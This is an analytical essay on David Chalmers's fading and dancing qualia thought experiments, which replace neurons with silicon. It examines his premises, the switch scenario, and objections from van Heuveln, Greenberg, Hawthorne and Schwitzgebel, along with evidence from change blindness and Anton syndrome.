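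It doesn't matter how experience changes along the way. It could change evenly, jump from red to blue at one point, or pass through strange colours first, which would only increase the total change. The argument against inverted qualia therefore doesn't need the disputed premise that experience cannot change abruptly. If experience did jump from red to blue between two neighbouring systems, those two would be the pair Chalmers is looking for.

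The sum assumes that two experiences can differ without anyone being able to tell. Someone might object that if we can't tell two shades apart, our experience of them is the same. Chalmers replies that we could then go from red to blue in a thousand unnoticeable changes and conclude that red and blue produce the same experience, which is ridiculous.

Chalmers counts a difference between two experiences as significant if one person who had both would notice it. But in his dancing qualia case, one person has both experiences and notices nothing. He must therefore mean a difference large enough for people to notice in ordinary life, when the colours in front of them change. Otherwise, his opponent could say that the two experiences were not noticeably different.

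### Bill and the switch

Suppose, for simplicity, that the first step is the noticeable one. The pair is then Dave, whose brain is all neurons, and Bill, whose brain is the same except for a silicon circuit in one small region. Both are looking at a red apple, but Dave's experience is red and Bill's is different. Bill's might be only a little bluer than Dave's, but Chalmers says we may as well suppose it is blue.

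Surgeons now put a silicon circuit just like Bill's into Dave's head, next to the neural circuit that does the same job. A switch controls which of the two affects the rest of the brain. Both circuits receive the same input all the time, so their states always correspond.

| System | Working circuit | Idle circuit | Experience of the apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave before the operation | neurons | none | red, by assumption |
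| Dave after the operation | neurons | silicon | red |
| Dave after the switch | silicon | neurons | blue |
| Bill | silicon | none | blue, by assumption |

The hypothesis of inverted qualia supplies only the first and last rows. The middle two require what this report calls the *dependence premise*, that a system's present experience depends on the present state and make-up of its working parts, not on its past or on circuits that affect nothing. Chalmers uses this premise without stating it as a general principle. It implies that the second system is the same as the first in every way that matters to experience, and the third the same as the fourth.

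Chalmers defends the second row by saying that the idle silicon does so little that "I might as well have eaten it". This is convincing for silicon that does nothing, but less so for the idle circuit in the third row, because Dave's own neurons still receive input and fire just as they did when he saw red. They have only lost their influence on the rest of his brain. Someone who thinks the firing of those neurons is what makes an experience red could say that there is still a red experience somewhere in Dave's head.

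Chalmers has two ways to avoid this complication. The switch could destroy the neural circuit, so the experience would change from red to blue only once. Or the surgeons could also disconnect the idle circuit from its inputs. Its state would then stop matching the working circuit's, so the switch would have to copy the current state across each time. I don't think either variation weakens the argument, since a single unnoticed change from red to blue is already a problem for his opponent.

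Starting with Dave is also a simplification. The ten-step derivation doesn't establish where in the series the noticeable step occurs. If it came between 60 and 70 per cent silicon, the person with the switch would already be mostly silicon. The noticing premise would have to hold for him too, although all our evidence for it comes from people with ordinary brains.

### What happens when someone flips the switch

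If the dependence premise is true, flipping the switch changes Dave's experience of the apple from red to blue, and flipping it back makes the experience red again. Flipping it repeatedly would make red and blue "dance" before his eyes.

Dave doesn't react to the flip, even by shifting his attention. The two circuits respond to every input in the same way, so the rest of his brain receives exactly the signals it would have received anyway. If he did react, the circuits would differ in function, contrary to the description of the case. Even if he is staring at the apple and thinking hard about its colour, his train of thought continues just as it would have if nobody had touched the switch.

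If judgments depend on organization, Dave cannot even have a silent thought that something strange just happened, because switching circuits leaves his organization unchanged. The same reply applies to Searle's helpless patient. In a shorter presentation of the argument from the same year, Chalmers (1995) adds that such a thought could never influence anything Dave later thought or did, since otherwise the two circuits would not be isomorphic.

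If the inverted qualia hypothesis were true, a rational and attentive person's experience could change repeatedly from red to blue without the person being able to notice. Chalmers finds this entirely implausible and rejects the hypothesis. He thinks it would leave consciousness and cognition connected by "only the most slender of threads".

Chalmers adds that if experience depends on the material that carries out a function, the dance might be happening to all of us, with our colour experiences switching all the time without our knowing. The molecules in our neurons change constantly, and evolution selects only for keeping the brain's functions stable through these changes. He says the only principled place to draw the line is at the level of function.

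This seems too quick, because his opponent might draw the line between living neurons and everything else. A neuron that replaces some of its molecules with others of the same kind is still a neuron, but a chip is not. The worry is more serious for someone who thinks experience depends on finer physical details.

If a real switch were installed in Chalmers, both sides predict that he would report a constant shade of red, so his report would not be evidence for either. Chalmers, however, thinks that the report, though not a proof, would be evidence that is hard to dispute seriously.

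### Using the switch against absent qualia

The same argument can be made against the hypothesis that Robot feels nothing. If vividness falls from 100 for Dave to 0 for Robot, at least one of the ten steps must lower it by 10 points or more. If the decline is even, one could put a switch between the circuits of the systems with 60 and 50 points. Flipping it back and forth would dim and brighten the subject's experience without his noticing. Chalmers describes the change more dramatically, as going from vivid to tepid and back.

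But the ten steps guarantee only that vividness drops somewhere. It might drop from 100 to 0 in one step, with no experience left. The switch would then only turn experience off and on, creating gaps like the unnoticed ones between frames that Mogensen mentions. When experience returned, the subject might be wrong about what he had felt a moment earlier, but not about his present experience. The original dancing case is worse for Chalmers's opponent because the subject is conscious throughout.

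So the argument against inverted qualia works whether experience changes smoothly or suddenly, but the version against absent qualia still depends on ruling out sudden loss. That version also gives Chalmers no new answer to Mogensen's suggestion that the middle systems are borderline cases. In the earlier example with 40 permissible cut-offs, a switch between 30 and 40 per cent silicon turns vivid experience off on 10 of the cut-offs and changes nothing on the other 30, so it never gives a conscious subject a dimmer experience. Mogensen notes that the dancing version was meant to exclude *fading* qualia, which his response doesn't involve.

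### Four gaps in the argument

Chalmers concedes that the dancing argument leaves a few possibilities open, though he finds none of them attractive.

One objection is that if an isomorph runs much faster or slower than a brain, a circuit taken from it would not work with the rest of Dave's brain. Chalmers replies that the experiment can use a version of the isomorph adjusted to run at the brain's speed. His opponent would then have to say that changing only the speed turns an experience of red into one of blue, which would be quite arbitrary.

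I find this persuasive for inversion but less so for absence. Some neuroscientists have tied consciousness to particular timescales. Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested that it is associated with neural oscillations of about 40 hertz, and Benjamin Libet suggested that it requires neural activity lasting about 500 milliseconds. A crowd of homunculi that needed years to complete one cycle would have no 40-hertz oscillations. Chalmers can answer that such timings matter in a brain only because they help make information available for controlling behaviour, which a slower system could do at its own pace. But this argument is separate from the switch thought experiment.

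A person's history is a harder problem, because the dependence premise assumes that it doesn't matter. After the switch, Dave has the same working parts as Bill but a different past. If a person's past could directly affect the colours he sees now, Dave might go on seeing red. Chalmers gives the example of physically identical twins born in different hemispheres, one of whom sees red where the other sees green.

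Chalmers replies that history plausibly affects experience by leaving traces in the brain, and that an effect without such traces would have to act across time with nothing physical to carry it. This is a good reason to doubt that a birthplace could change how an apple looks. Still, Fred Dretske has defended a theory on which history matters in this way. As Chalmers mentions in an endnote, the theory implies that a system has experiences only if the relevant processes were selected for in the right way in the past, so a perfect functional duplicate with the wrong history would feel nothing. Chalmers rejects the theory on other grounds. He also notes that history can vary from system to system in the fading case, unlike in the dancing case, so the fading argument still applies to a view like Dretske's.

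The argument does not rule out very mild inversions. If one isomorph sees a dark red where the other sees a slightly darker red, with nine shades in between that nobody could tell from their neighbours, then all ten steps may be unnoticeable. One could use fewer, larger steps, but Chalmers thinks that switching half the brain at once might create a new person, who would have no change to notice. He thinks switching 20 or 25 per cent might be safe. The table gives the minimum size of the largest step, in units of the smallest noticeable difference.

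| Share of the brain replaced in one step | Number of steps | Ends 40 units apart | Ends 9 units apart | Ends 3 units apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 10 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 20 per cent | 5 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 25 per cent | 4 | 10 | 2.25 | 0.75 |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 20 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

With steps of 25 per cent, the argument works against the 9-unit inversion but not the 3-unit one. Chalmers's best reply is that colour experience probably doesn't depend equally on every part of the brain. If it depends largely on a small area of the visual cortex, which is a reasonable but uncertain assumption, one small replacement could produce the whole inversion, and the argument would then work against any inversion large enough to notice.

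Chalmers also says it would be arbitrary for the world to allow small inversions but no large ones. I am less sure. The time a pendulum takes to swing depends mainly on its length and very slightly on how widely it swings, and nobody finds that arbitrary. Perhaps experience likewise depends mainly on organization and very slightly on material. Chalmers calls such differences too small to be interesting, and for most purposes they would be. But his principle is that isomorphs have qualitatively *identical* experiences, and the switch alone would support only the claim that their experiences are very similar.

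The remaining gap concerns experience that the subject isn't attending to. Colours at the edge of Dave's visual field might change without his noticing, and experiments on change blindness suggest that people do miss such changes. Chalmers replies that nothing follows about colours Dave *is* attending to. His opponent would have to say that the material matters at the edge of vision but not where Dave is looking, so that a green patch would flip back to red as soon as he attended to it. This reply seems right to me, because the experimenter can wait until Dave is concentrating on the apple before flipping the switch. Inattention could therefore hide only an inversion that disappeared whenever Dave attended to it.

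### Rewiring in place of replacement

Another objection is that ordinary rewiring could produce dancing qualia, so they are not so absurd. Suppose surgeons cross the connections leading into the central areas of Dave's brain, so that blue things have the effects that red things used to. They then rewire all the connections leading out of those areas to compensate, so his behaviour stays the same. His experience would almost certainly switch from red to blue, but he would never say so.

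Chalmers points out that the second half of this operation would be extremely hard. The central areas send out memories, motor instructions and much else, and there is no simple way to turn a "red" output into a "blue" one. The surgeons would probably have to simulate the whole central area to work out what each output should have been, and the simulation would then control Dave in place of the area itself.

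Even if the rewiring were possible, it would preserve only Dave's behaviour. His central areas would be in different states from before, so he could think that something had gone wrong. Chalmers imagines that Dave would notice the change and try to act on it, but would feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with his movements. This is close to Searle's helpless patient, but much more credible because the processing has changed. The objection therefore gives no example of an attentive person who fails to notice his own dancing qualia.

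### Which argument is stronger?

Chalmers originally preferred the dancing argument even against absent qualia. He wrote that an opponent might bring herself to accept Joe's case, but that dancing qualia seemed "an order of magnitude more difficult to accept". Joe is only out of touch with a steady experience, whereas Dave fails to notice sudden, striking changes that happen repeatedly while he is looking straight at them. Chalmers later changed his mind. Mogensen cites a note in *The Character of Consciousness* (2010) for this but doesn't report a reason.

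The suddenness of the switch may matter less than Chalmers originally thought. We usually notice sudden changes more easily than slow ones, but a sudden change normally sends a different signal through the brain, and the switch doesn't. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, illustrates this with a deliberately simple model in which a module at the front of the brain introspects using input from the visual cortex at the back. If surgeons alter the back of the brain but keep its output the same, the module has nothing to detect, however large or sudden the change in experience.

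The dancing argument also needs more premises than the fading one. It requires the dependence premise and the premise that the person who sees blue after the switch is the same person who saw red before it. The fading argument needs neither, because Joe's mistake is about a single moment. But only the dancing argument addresses inverted qualia, and it does so without assuming that experience changes smoothly. I would therefore use the dancing argument against inverted qualia and the fading argument against absent qualia, where the switch adds premises and sudden loss must still be ruled out.

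## A change of experience and the experience of a change

Van Heuveln and colleagues object to the premise that the person who sees blue after the switch is the same person who saw red before it.

### CarboBob and SiliBob

Van Heuveln and colleagues name the person with the switch Bob, and the circuit with a silicon duplicate is his visual cortex. They distinguish two physical systems:

- CarboBob consists of Bob's body, his original visual cortex and the rest of his brain.
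- SiliBob consists of the same body, the silicon cortex and the same rest of the brain.

Only one of the two is connected at any moment, meaning that its cortex affects the rest of the brain and its reports come out of Bob's mouth. If the inverted qualia hypothesis is true, CarboBob sees the apple as red and SiliBob sees it as blue, so flipping the switch replaces a system that sees red with one that sees blue.

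This is a change of experience, but it doesn't follow that anyone experiences a change. If a security guard who feels cold takes over from one who feels warm, the guard on duty has gone from warm to cold, but neither guard has felt a change. Van Heuveln and colleagues accuse Chalmers of equivocating between the two ideas. Their "Crucial Question" is whether the newly connected system experiences any change after someone flips the switch. They say Chalmers needs the answer to be "yes" but gives no reason for it.

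They suspect that Chalmers's wording misled him. He wrote of red and blue dancing before the system's "inner eye", and of "you" using first one visual cortex and then the other. This suggests that the rest of the brain is an observer to which the cortex delivers colours. But the rest of the brain can't see anything without a visual cortex. Only the whole system sees the apple, and that system is different after the switch.

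### Three arguments for answering "no"

Van Heuveln and colleagues also argue that the gap can't be closed, because the answer to the Crucial Question is "no".

They first argue that to experience a change of colour, a system presumably has to compare the colour it sees now with one it remembers. If the brain stored past experiences, SiliBob could look up CarboBob's red and find that it differed from his own blue. But Chalmers is a dualist, and on his view experiences are not themselves physical states, so a brain can't store an experience as such.

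Van Heuveln and colleagues propose that we remember a colour by rebuilding the experience with some of the same mechanisms that first produced it, and they say psychological evidence supports this. In Bob's case, those mechanisms are in the visual cortex. SiliBob therefore rebuilds the memory with silicon, and the apple he remembers is blue, like the one he sees. As far as he can tell, it was always blue. When the switch goes back, CarboBob sees a red apple and remembers a red one.

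In the second argument, the switch replaces Bob's whole brain. Each flip instantly creates a copy of his current brain in the other material and destroys the old one. The silicon brain would be exactly the same if no carbon brain had ever existed, so van Heuveln and colleagues think its owner clearly has no access to what CarboBob saw. Even if the switch replaced the whole body, SiliBob would not exclaim that he had just become conscious. They argue that the original case is no different, since an idle cortex has no effect on what the connected system does or feels.

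The third argument combines these ideas:

1. If SiliBob experiences a change, some present physical state of his must go with that experience.
2. His present physical state is the same as it would have been if he had been the connected system all along.
3. If he had been connected all along, he would have experienced no change.
4. Therefore, he experiences no change now.

### Does this refute the reductio?

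The third argument seems sound if experience depends only on the present state and make-up of a system's working parts, which Chalmers also assumes. It still allows for people to experience changes. If someone paints a red apple blue in front of Bob, his brain keeps traces of the earlier signals. Its state therefore differs from what it would have been if the apple had always been blue, whereas the switch leaves no such trace.

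But Chalmers had already reached the same conclusion when he argued that there was no room in the brain for the thought that something had changed. In his reply to van Heuveln and colleagues, he says his argument needs a single individual whose experiences change, but not one who notices the change, "which obviously can't happen in this set-up".

To "experience a change" can mean to have one's experiences change or to notice that they have changed. Someone who loses his hearing over thirty years has different experiences at the end than at the beginning, though he may never have noticed the decline. All three arguments show that Bob would not *notice* a change, which is the consequence Chalmers calls absurd in someone who is rational and paying attention. To block the reductio, van Heuveln and colleagues would also have to show that no single subject has both the red and the blue experiences.

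The memory argument makes it easier to understand why Bob doesn't notice the change. He is like someone measuring a table with a ruler that has shrunk in proportion to it. Schwitzgebel makes a similar point about an introspective mechanism whose input stays the same after the switch. If these arguments are right, the noticing premise is less secure than it looks, but this objection is different from the charge of equivocation.

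The memory argument also assumes that the switched circuit contains whatever gives remembered colours their quality. Van Heuveln and colleagues defend this by saying that CarboBob and SiliBob could not otherwise differ in what they see. That difference shows that the circuit contributes to seeing colours, but remembering them might also rely on tissue elsewhere. SiliBob might then see blue, remember red and still judge that the two match, which would be even stranger than the original dancing qualia. The smaller the circuit, the more likely it is to leave out tissue that remembering relies on, and Chalmers wants the circuit to be small.

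### One person or two?

Chalmers concedes that his argument fails if the switch creates a new person, so he replaces only about a tenth of the brain at a time.

The whole-brain swap is therefore a poor guide to the original case. Van Heuveln and colleagues may be right that the two cases are alike in how physical states relate to experience, but it doesn't follow that they are also alike in who has the experience.

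In his reply, Chalmers adds that the share replaced could be 5 per cent or less "without too much cost". In the earlier example, where red and blue are 40 units apart, replacing 10 per cent guarantees a step of 4 units, replacing 5 per cent guarantees 2, and replacing 2.5 per cent guarantees 1, which is only just noticeable. Replacing less makes it more plausible that Bob survives, but it guarantees only a smaller change in his colour experience, unless that experience depends mainly on one small region.

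Greenberg (1998), in *On Chalmers' "Principle of Organizational Invariance" and His "Dancing Qualia" and "Fading Qualia" Thought Experiments*, thought that the principle could be true but that the thought experiments did not support it. Chalmers describes Greenberg's objection as being that the switch gives us two instantiations of a system and no inner eye before which the colours could dance. Greenberg allowed that Bob might feel like the same person throughout and say so, but denied that this made him the same person.

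Chalmers agrees that the feeling and the claim of being the same person aren't enough. Someone with 75 per cent of his brain replaced would presumably also feel and claim to be the same person, and Chalmers thinks he would be wrong. But Chalmers thinks that replacing a small subsystem preserves the person as well as the feeling and the claim.

Van Heuveln and colleagues would rather not count individuals at all. They say that one can reasonably identify an individual by his physical make-up, which gives two Bobs, or by his functional organization, which gives one, and that relying on either criterion begs the question. However, the physical criterion has to allow for some replacement, because people survive the constant replacement of molecules in their brains. It is hard to see why the criterion should allow for this but not for the replacement of a small part of the visual cortex. A stroke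 that destroyed the same tissue would damage Bob's sight, but nobody would think it had made him a different person.

Counting two subjects also has an odd consequence for Bob's other experiences. Suppose he has a headache while he looks at the apple. The switch doesn't affect the neurons involved in the headache, but if CarboBob and SiliBob are different subjects, one subject's headache ends at the flip and another's begins. One could accept this, but it makes the two-subject view a less attractive way to avoid dancing qualia.

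Chalmers's own position also implies an undetectable error about the past. If replacing three-quarters of a brain at once creates a new person, that person will seem to remember looking at the apple a minute ago. He will be wrong, because he did not exist then, and no amount of attention will reveal the mistake. Chalmers therefore can't reject dancing qualia merely because they involve such an error. He has to say that it is worse for someone to be unable to detect a change between experiences that were all his own.

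### Which of Bob's beliefs are false?

The switch might change what Bob believes as well as what he sees. Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, argues that some beliefs about experience take their content from the experience itself. He uses Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a neuroscientist who knows all the physical facts about colour vision but has only ever seen in black and white. When Mary first sees a tomato, she attends to her experience and forms a concept of its quality. Chalmers adds an Inverted Mary, who is physically just like Mary but has green experiences where Mary has red ones. She forms a concept of a different quality, so the two have different beliefs about what it is like to see tomatoes.

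Chalmers calls this kind of concept a *direct phenomenal concept*. He pictures it as having a "slot" that the quality of the current experience fills. If someone applies the concept to that same experience, the resulting belief can't be false. When the experience changes rapidly, so does the content of the belief. This infallibility is narrow, since most beliefs about experience use older concepts, such as a general concept of pain, and can be mistaken. Someone who expects a burn, for example, may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one.

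Suppose that Bob is thinking "I see this colour now" when the switch flips. "This colour" refers to red before the flip and blue afterwards, so he correctly believes first that he is having a red experience and then that he is having a blue one. He would use the same words in both cases and would not notice that his belief had changed.

The belief "this is the colour I saw a moment ago" is more complicated, because it also refers to the past. Bob can't simply keep his direct concept of red, because according to Chalmers such a concept lasts only as long as the experience that gives it its content, or perhaps a few moments longer in vivid visual memory. If Bob means the colour he was actually seeing, his belief is false, because that colour was red. If he means the colour he now seems to remember, and the silicon circuit has reconstructed that memory as blue, he is right that it matches what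 he sees, but he wrongly assumes that he remembers the earlier colour correctly.

| Belief just after the first switch to silicon | If one subject has both experiences | If CarboBob and SiliBob are different subjects |
|---|---|---|
| "I see this colour now" | true | true |
| "This is the colour I seem to remember" | true, if the silicon circuit rebuilds the memory | true, if the silicon circuit rebuilds the memory |
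| "This is the colour I saw a moment ago" | false, because he saw red | false, because SiliBob saw nothing |

So SiliBob still makes an error he can't detect, even if we count two subjects. Van Heuveln and colleagues themselves say that he will remember looking at an apple from a time when he was "off". He is wrong about having seen the apple at all, much like the person with three-quarters of a new brain.

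This account of belief seems to conflict with Chalmers's reply to Searle that an isomorph's brain has no room for new beliefs. If Bob's experience changes from red to blue, he acquires a new belief about blue even though his organization stays the same. But Chalmers can say that organization determines whether Bob judges two colours to be the same or different, while experience determines only which colours the judgment is about. Putting blue in place of red can't turn the judgment "these are the same" into "these are different", so Bob still can't come to believe that his experience has changed.

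Direct concepts are less help to Joe, the system with faded experience. He can form a true belief about his faint pink, but he also judges that certain shades look different to him, although his experiences of them are alike. Chalmers says that a judgment comparing two direct concepts can be false even if each concept is accurate.

### Red and blue at the same time

In Hawthorne's *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* (2006), a subject makes this kind of comparison while his qualia dance. Fred and Twin Fred are physical duplicates. Each is told that the colour in the right half of his visual field will change three or four times in the next five minutes without his knowing when. This is a lie in Fred's case, and his whole visual field stays red. The right half of Twin Fred's visual field does switch between red and blue, as he was told, while the left half stays red.

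Both men make three judgments, each time using the words "thus is thus". After two minutes, they compare the colour on the left with itself, which is trivial. After three minutes, they compare left with right, and both are correct because Twin Fred's right side happens to be red at that moment. After four minutes, they repeat the comparison. Fred is correct, but Twin Fred is wrong because his right side is now blue.

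Hawthorne is arguing against a theory of content, not against Chalmers's reductio. On a *direct reference* theory, the content of a term or concept is just the thing it refers to. Gottlob Frege's classic objection uses "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for Venus. The thought that Hesperus is Hesperus is trivial, but it took observation to establish that Hesperus is Phosphorus, so the two thoughts seem to differ in content. Hawthorne argues that Twin Fred's first two judgments differ in the same way. In both, he judges of red that it is red, but he can be certain of the first without evidence and should hesitate over the second. Philosophers who accept Frege's objection and think that physical duplicates could differ in experience should therefore reject direct reference for concepts of experience.

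Chalmers, one of the philosophers Hawthorne has in mind, replied that reasoning alone can justify a thought even if a particular person can't do the reasoning. Suppose someone tampers with Fred's mind so that he sometimes thinks 5 + 7 = 12 and sometimes 5 + 7 = 14, and can't tell the difference. Fred may not be justified in believing either, but good reasoning could still justify the first. Hawthorne had anticipated a reply of this kind and found it implausible, because Twin Fred's doubts seem much more like doubts about whether Hesperus is Phosphorus than like a failure of reasoning.

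None of this implies that dancing qualia could happen under the actual laws of nature. Hawthorne says that physical duplicates like these may well be impossible under those laws. But he suggests that a mild version of Twin Fred's error may be easy to produce in ordinary life, with two colour chips that cause slightly different experiences nobody can tell apart.

Twin Fred's last judgment suggests a way to avoid the equivocation objection. Suppose the silicon circuit replaces only the part of Bob's visual cortex that serves the right half of his visual field, and he is looking at an evenly painted red wall. If the colour he sees in each half depends on the circuit that serves it, he will see red on the left and blue on the right, but judge that the wall looks the same colour all over. A rebuilt memory can't explain this mistake, because both colours are in front of him at once. It also doesn't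 matter whether he would survive a switch, since he could have had the mixed cortex all his life.

An opponent of organizational invariance could deny that the two halves depend on separate circuits, perhaps by adopting a holism like Mogensen's, on which each part of an experience depends on the whole pattern of brain activity. Otherwise, she must accept that a rational person could look carefully at red and blue side by side and be unable to tell that they differ.

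## Is it absurd to be so wrong about one's own experience?

Joe believes his faint pink experience is bright red. Dave stares at an apple and doesn't notice that his experience of it has changed from red to blue. Chalmers's reductio depends on the claim that a clear-headed person couldn't make mistakes like these. He treats the accuracy premise and the noticing premise as empirical regularities, so evidence about real people can count for or against them.

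### What the premises require

Chalmers words the premises slightly differently from place to place. With all his conditions included, they amount to this:

- *Accuracy premise*: if a being is conscious, rational and attentive, has the concepts it needs to think about its experience, and has no impairment in the way it forms beliefs, then it isn't massively wrong about its present experience.
- *Noticing premise*: if someone's experience changes significantly while he is rational and paying attention, then he is able to notice the change.

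Neither premise implies that people are infallible. You can mistake crimson for scarlet, or think that today's toothache is worse than yesterday's when it is milder. Joe's mistakes are far more extensive, because he is wrong about the colours, the noise and his headache all at once. The premises also allow for people who have no opinion about some part of their experience. A man engrossed in a film may not have considered whether his back hurts, but he could find out by paying attention to it.

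The conditions exclude many apparent counterexamples, such as drunks, toddlers and people with delusions. But they would make the accuracy premise empty if being massively wrong about one's experience were enough to count as impaired, because nobody could then be a counterexample. Impairment therefore needs a separate test. Chalmers checks whether someone makes poor inferences, has a psychiatric disorder that biases reasoning, or confabulates (sincerely makes things up), and none of these is true of Joe.

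### The evidence from ordinary life

Chalmers's main evidence is that when experience fades in familiar cases, such as falling asleep, functioning changes too. A sleeper who believes he is having intense experiences is no exception, because he is probably dreaming and very likely is having them. People with blindsight, who respond to things they seem not to see, also fit this pattern. They typically say they see nothing and are only guessing, so their reports have changed along with their experience.

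Chalmers also uses the example of dogs, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has measured a dog's experience and compared it with the dog's behaviour. We infer that dogs experience fewer colours than we do from the fact that they can distinguish fewer, so the example can't show independently that experience and function go together. Sleep is a better example, because each of us can remember being drowsy.

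All the evidence also comes from creatures with neurons. Suppose one hypothesis ties experience to functional organization and a rival ties it to active neurons. An ordinary human brain has both, so both hypotheses predict that people will usually describe their experience correctly, and the fact that they do can't favour either. Chalmers could reply that a rule about all conscious beings is simpler than one about conscious beings made of neurons. That is a fair reason to prefer the general rule, but it comes from simplicity and not from observation.

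Chalmers also supports the premise that we would notice dancing qualia by arguing from what we would lose without it. He says we dismiss the worry that our own qualia are dancing all the time, as the molecules in our neurons change, because we assume we would notice. An opponent who thinks an attentive person could miss a change from red to blue has given up that assumption, so she can't use it to answer a sceptic who asks how she knows the sky has looked the same to her for the last minute.

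She might retreat to the narrower principle that people notice a change in experience if it alters the signals passing through their brains. But this doesn't cover the molecular changes that worry Chalmers, which leave those signals unchanged. Her best answer is still that a neuron with some new molecules remains a neuron, while a chip isn't one. This may well be enough, but it makes her confidence about the sky depend on a theory of neurons, and most people are confident about the sky without having such a theory.

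### People who deny that they are blind

In Anton syndrome, a rare condition, a person goes blind but insists that he can see. The eyes still work, but the visual areas at the back of both halves of the brain are damaged, usually by a stroke. A patient asked to describe a doctor's clothes may give a confident answer that is completely wrong. He walks into furniture, and may explain this by saying that the room is dark or that he has lost his glasses.

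Mogensen notes that Anton syndrome closely resembles one version of Joe's case, in which chips replace only the neurons that carry visual information and Joe goes blind without noticing. Since the syndrome is real, Chalmers has to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness should be so much harder to accept.

Chalmers replies that these patients are no longer fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form a person's beliefs are damaged, he says, "anything goes", and the person might equally believe that he is Napoleon. Joe, by contrast, converses sensibly and doesn't make up stories. We can see the patients' impairment without knowing anything about their experience, so Chalmers isn't simply defining anyone who is wrong about his own experience as irrational. A patient ignores strong evidence, for example, when he collides with a table and still says he can see it.

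A patient with Anton syndrome has to reason badly to keep believing that he can see, because he must ignore evidence that he is blind. Joe has no such evidence to ignore. He would catch a ball, read the scoreboard and sort the uniforms by shade, so he would have to reason badly to doubt that he can see. The comparison therefore removes a counterexample to the accuracy premise, but it also makes Joe's error look less surprising than the patient's.

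The patients may not be wrong about their experience, either. Chalmers says only that they "likely" have no visual experiences. Some might have vivid mental images and mistake them for sight. They would then be wrong about what is in front of them and about what caused the images, but right that they are having some kind of visual experience.

### Changes that people miss

Healthy people make striking mistakes too. In 1997, Ronald Rensink, Kevin O'Regan and James Clark showed people a photograph that alternated with an altered copy, in which an object had moved, disappeared or changed colour. Each picture stayed up for about a quarter of a second, with a blank screen for 80 milliseconds before the next. The viewers knew that something was changing and were searching for it. They needed 17 alternations on average, or about 11 seconds, to find a change to something of minor interest, and about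 7 alternations to find a change to the main subject. Without the blank screen, they usually found the change in about a second.

In a study published in 1998, Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin tried something similar in person. One of their team stopped pedestrians on a university campus to ask for directions. While they were talking, two men carrying a door walked between them, and the questioner swapped places with one of the men behind it. Only 7 of the 15 pedestrians noticed that they were talking to somebody else. When the questioners dressed as construction workers, 4 of 12 pedestrians noticed.

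Whether these people missed a change in their *experience* depends on what they experienced before and after. If a viewer experiences a whole photograph in detail, then his experience changed when the engine vanished from a picture of an aeroplane, and he failed to notice. But he missed the change because his attention was elsewhere, which the noticing premise allows, and the change becomes obvious as soon as he attends to the engine. If he experiences in detail only what he is attending to, his experience may not have changed. On this account, the experiment has no bearing on the premise.

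Schwitzgebel thought in 2010 that the switched questioner was a harder case for Chalmers, because people normally attend to whoever is talking to them. But people can attend to someone without attending to his face or the colour of his jacket. A pedestrian explaining the way to the library may register only that a young man is lost. Dave, however, is thinking about the colour of the apple when the switch flips.

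The blank screen counts more heavily against Chalmers. When one picture directly replaces another, the altered part produces a sudden local signal in the visual system, which draws the viewer's attention there. The blank screen hides that signal by making everything change at once. This suggests that people notice sudden changes so easily because of the signal, and Dave's switch produces no such signal. The experiments give a reason to doubt that Dave would notice his change as easily as we notice ordinary ones, although they don't show that an attentive person could miss a change from red to blue.

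### Giving introspection the same signals

Schwitzgebel's simple 2010 model makes the same point about introspection. In it, an introspective module receives the same input whatever happens to visual experience. *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (Schwitzgebel 2024) develops the model further. Suppose the module sends queries to other parts of the brain, such as whether red experience is occurring in the visual areas, and bases its judgment on the replies. If a chip replaces those areas and produces no red experience, it will still send the reply that living tissue would have sent. The module will then produce the judgment that the person is seeing red.

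He compares this to looking at a tree. In good light and at 50 feet, you can reliably tell that a tree is green. Suppose somebody replaces it with a red tree and puts a device in front of it that turns the red light green. You would get the colour wrong, but nobody would be surprised or conclude that your eyesight is poor.

A defender of Chalmers might object that the module doesn't observe experiences elsewhere in the brain, because to experience red may just *be* to have "red" represented in the module. Schwitzgebel answers that the surgeons would then have to build the duplicate circuit for the module itself. After the switch, the silicon module would represent the colour in the same functional way as the living one did, so the person would have no concept or memory that could reveal the difference. He thinks we already meet a mild version of this problem. Someone who sees a shade of maroon,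 blinks, and then sees a very slightly different one may not notice the change because their memory for colours isn't precise enough. The difference between red and blue is far larger, but Schwitzgebel says the failure to notice it has the same kind of explanation.

Schwitzgebel calls the querying module a cartoon model. Real introspection is probably messier, but he thinks it is up to Chalmers to show that no mixture of the two explanations would work. Schwitzgebel (2025) argues more briefly in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* that this is just where we should expect introspection to fail, because the chips would perfectly mimic whatever our introspective processes normally rely on.

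This explains how Joe could be wrong without assuming anything about introspection that Chalmers rejects. Chalmers says that Joe's judgments would match Dave's because the two are functional isomorphs, so the fact that produces the absurdity also explains it. The explanation doesn't make Joe's case likely. But Chalmers had argued that such a case would involve a bizarre separation of consciousness from cognition, and the separation is less bizarre if anyone who believed in absent qualia would have predicted it.

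### Whose word should a doubter take?

Schwitzgebel's 2024 post also raises an objection that doesn't depend on how introspection works. Chalmers's argument is meant to persuade people who are undecided about Robot. Robot says that he sees bright red, but these people don't take his word for it, or they wouldn't need the argument. Schwitzgebel asks why they should then trust Joe. He called this the "audience problem" in an earlier post that Stephen Downes summarized.

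Suppose that if Robot feels nothing, a system that is 60 per cent silicon also feels nothing, but we can't be sure about one that is 50 per cent silicon. These figures are hypothetical. Someone who distrusts Robot's reports should also distrust those of the 60 per cent system. The 50 per cent system is only slightly different and says the same things. We could extend our trust in Dave's reports along the series towards Robot, or our distrust of Robot's reports back towards Dave. Schwitzgebel sees no reason in the thought experiment to prefer extending trust.

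Insisting that introspection is infallible wouldn't help. If it is, Robot's claims about his experience can't come from introspection, because they are false. We would then have to ask whether Joe is introspecting or only producing the same sentences.

Chalmers has an answer to the charge of inconsistency, because the accuracy premise is only about conscious beings. Someone can distrust Robot because Robot might feel nothing, and still hold that any rational being who does feel something will describe it roughly correctly. Joe is conscious by hypothesis, so the premise applies to him and not to Robot.

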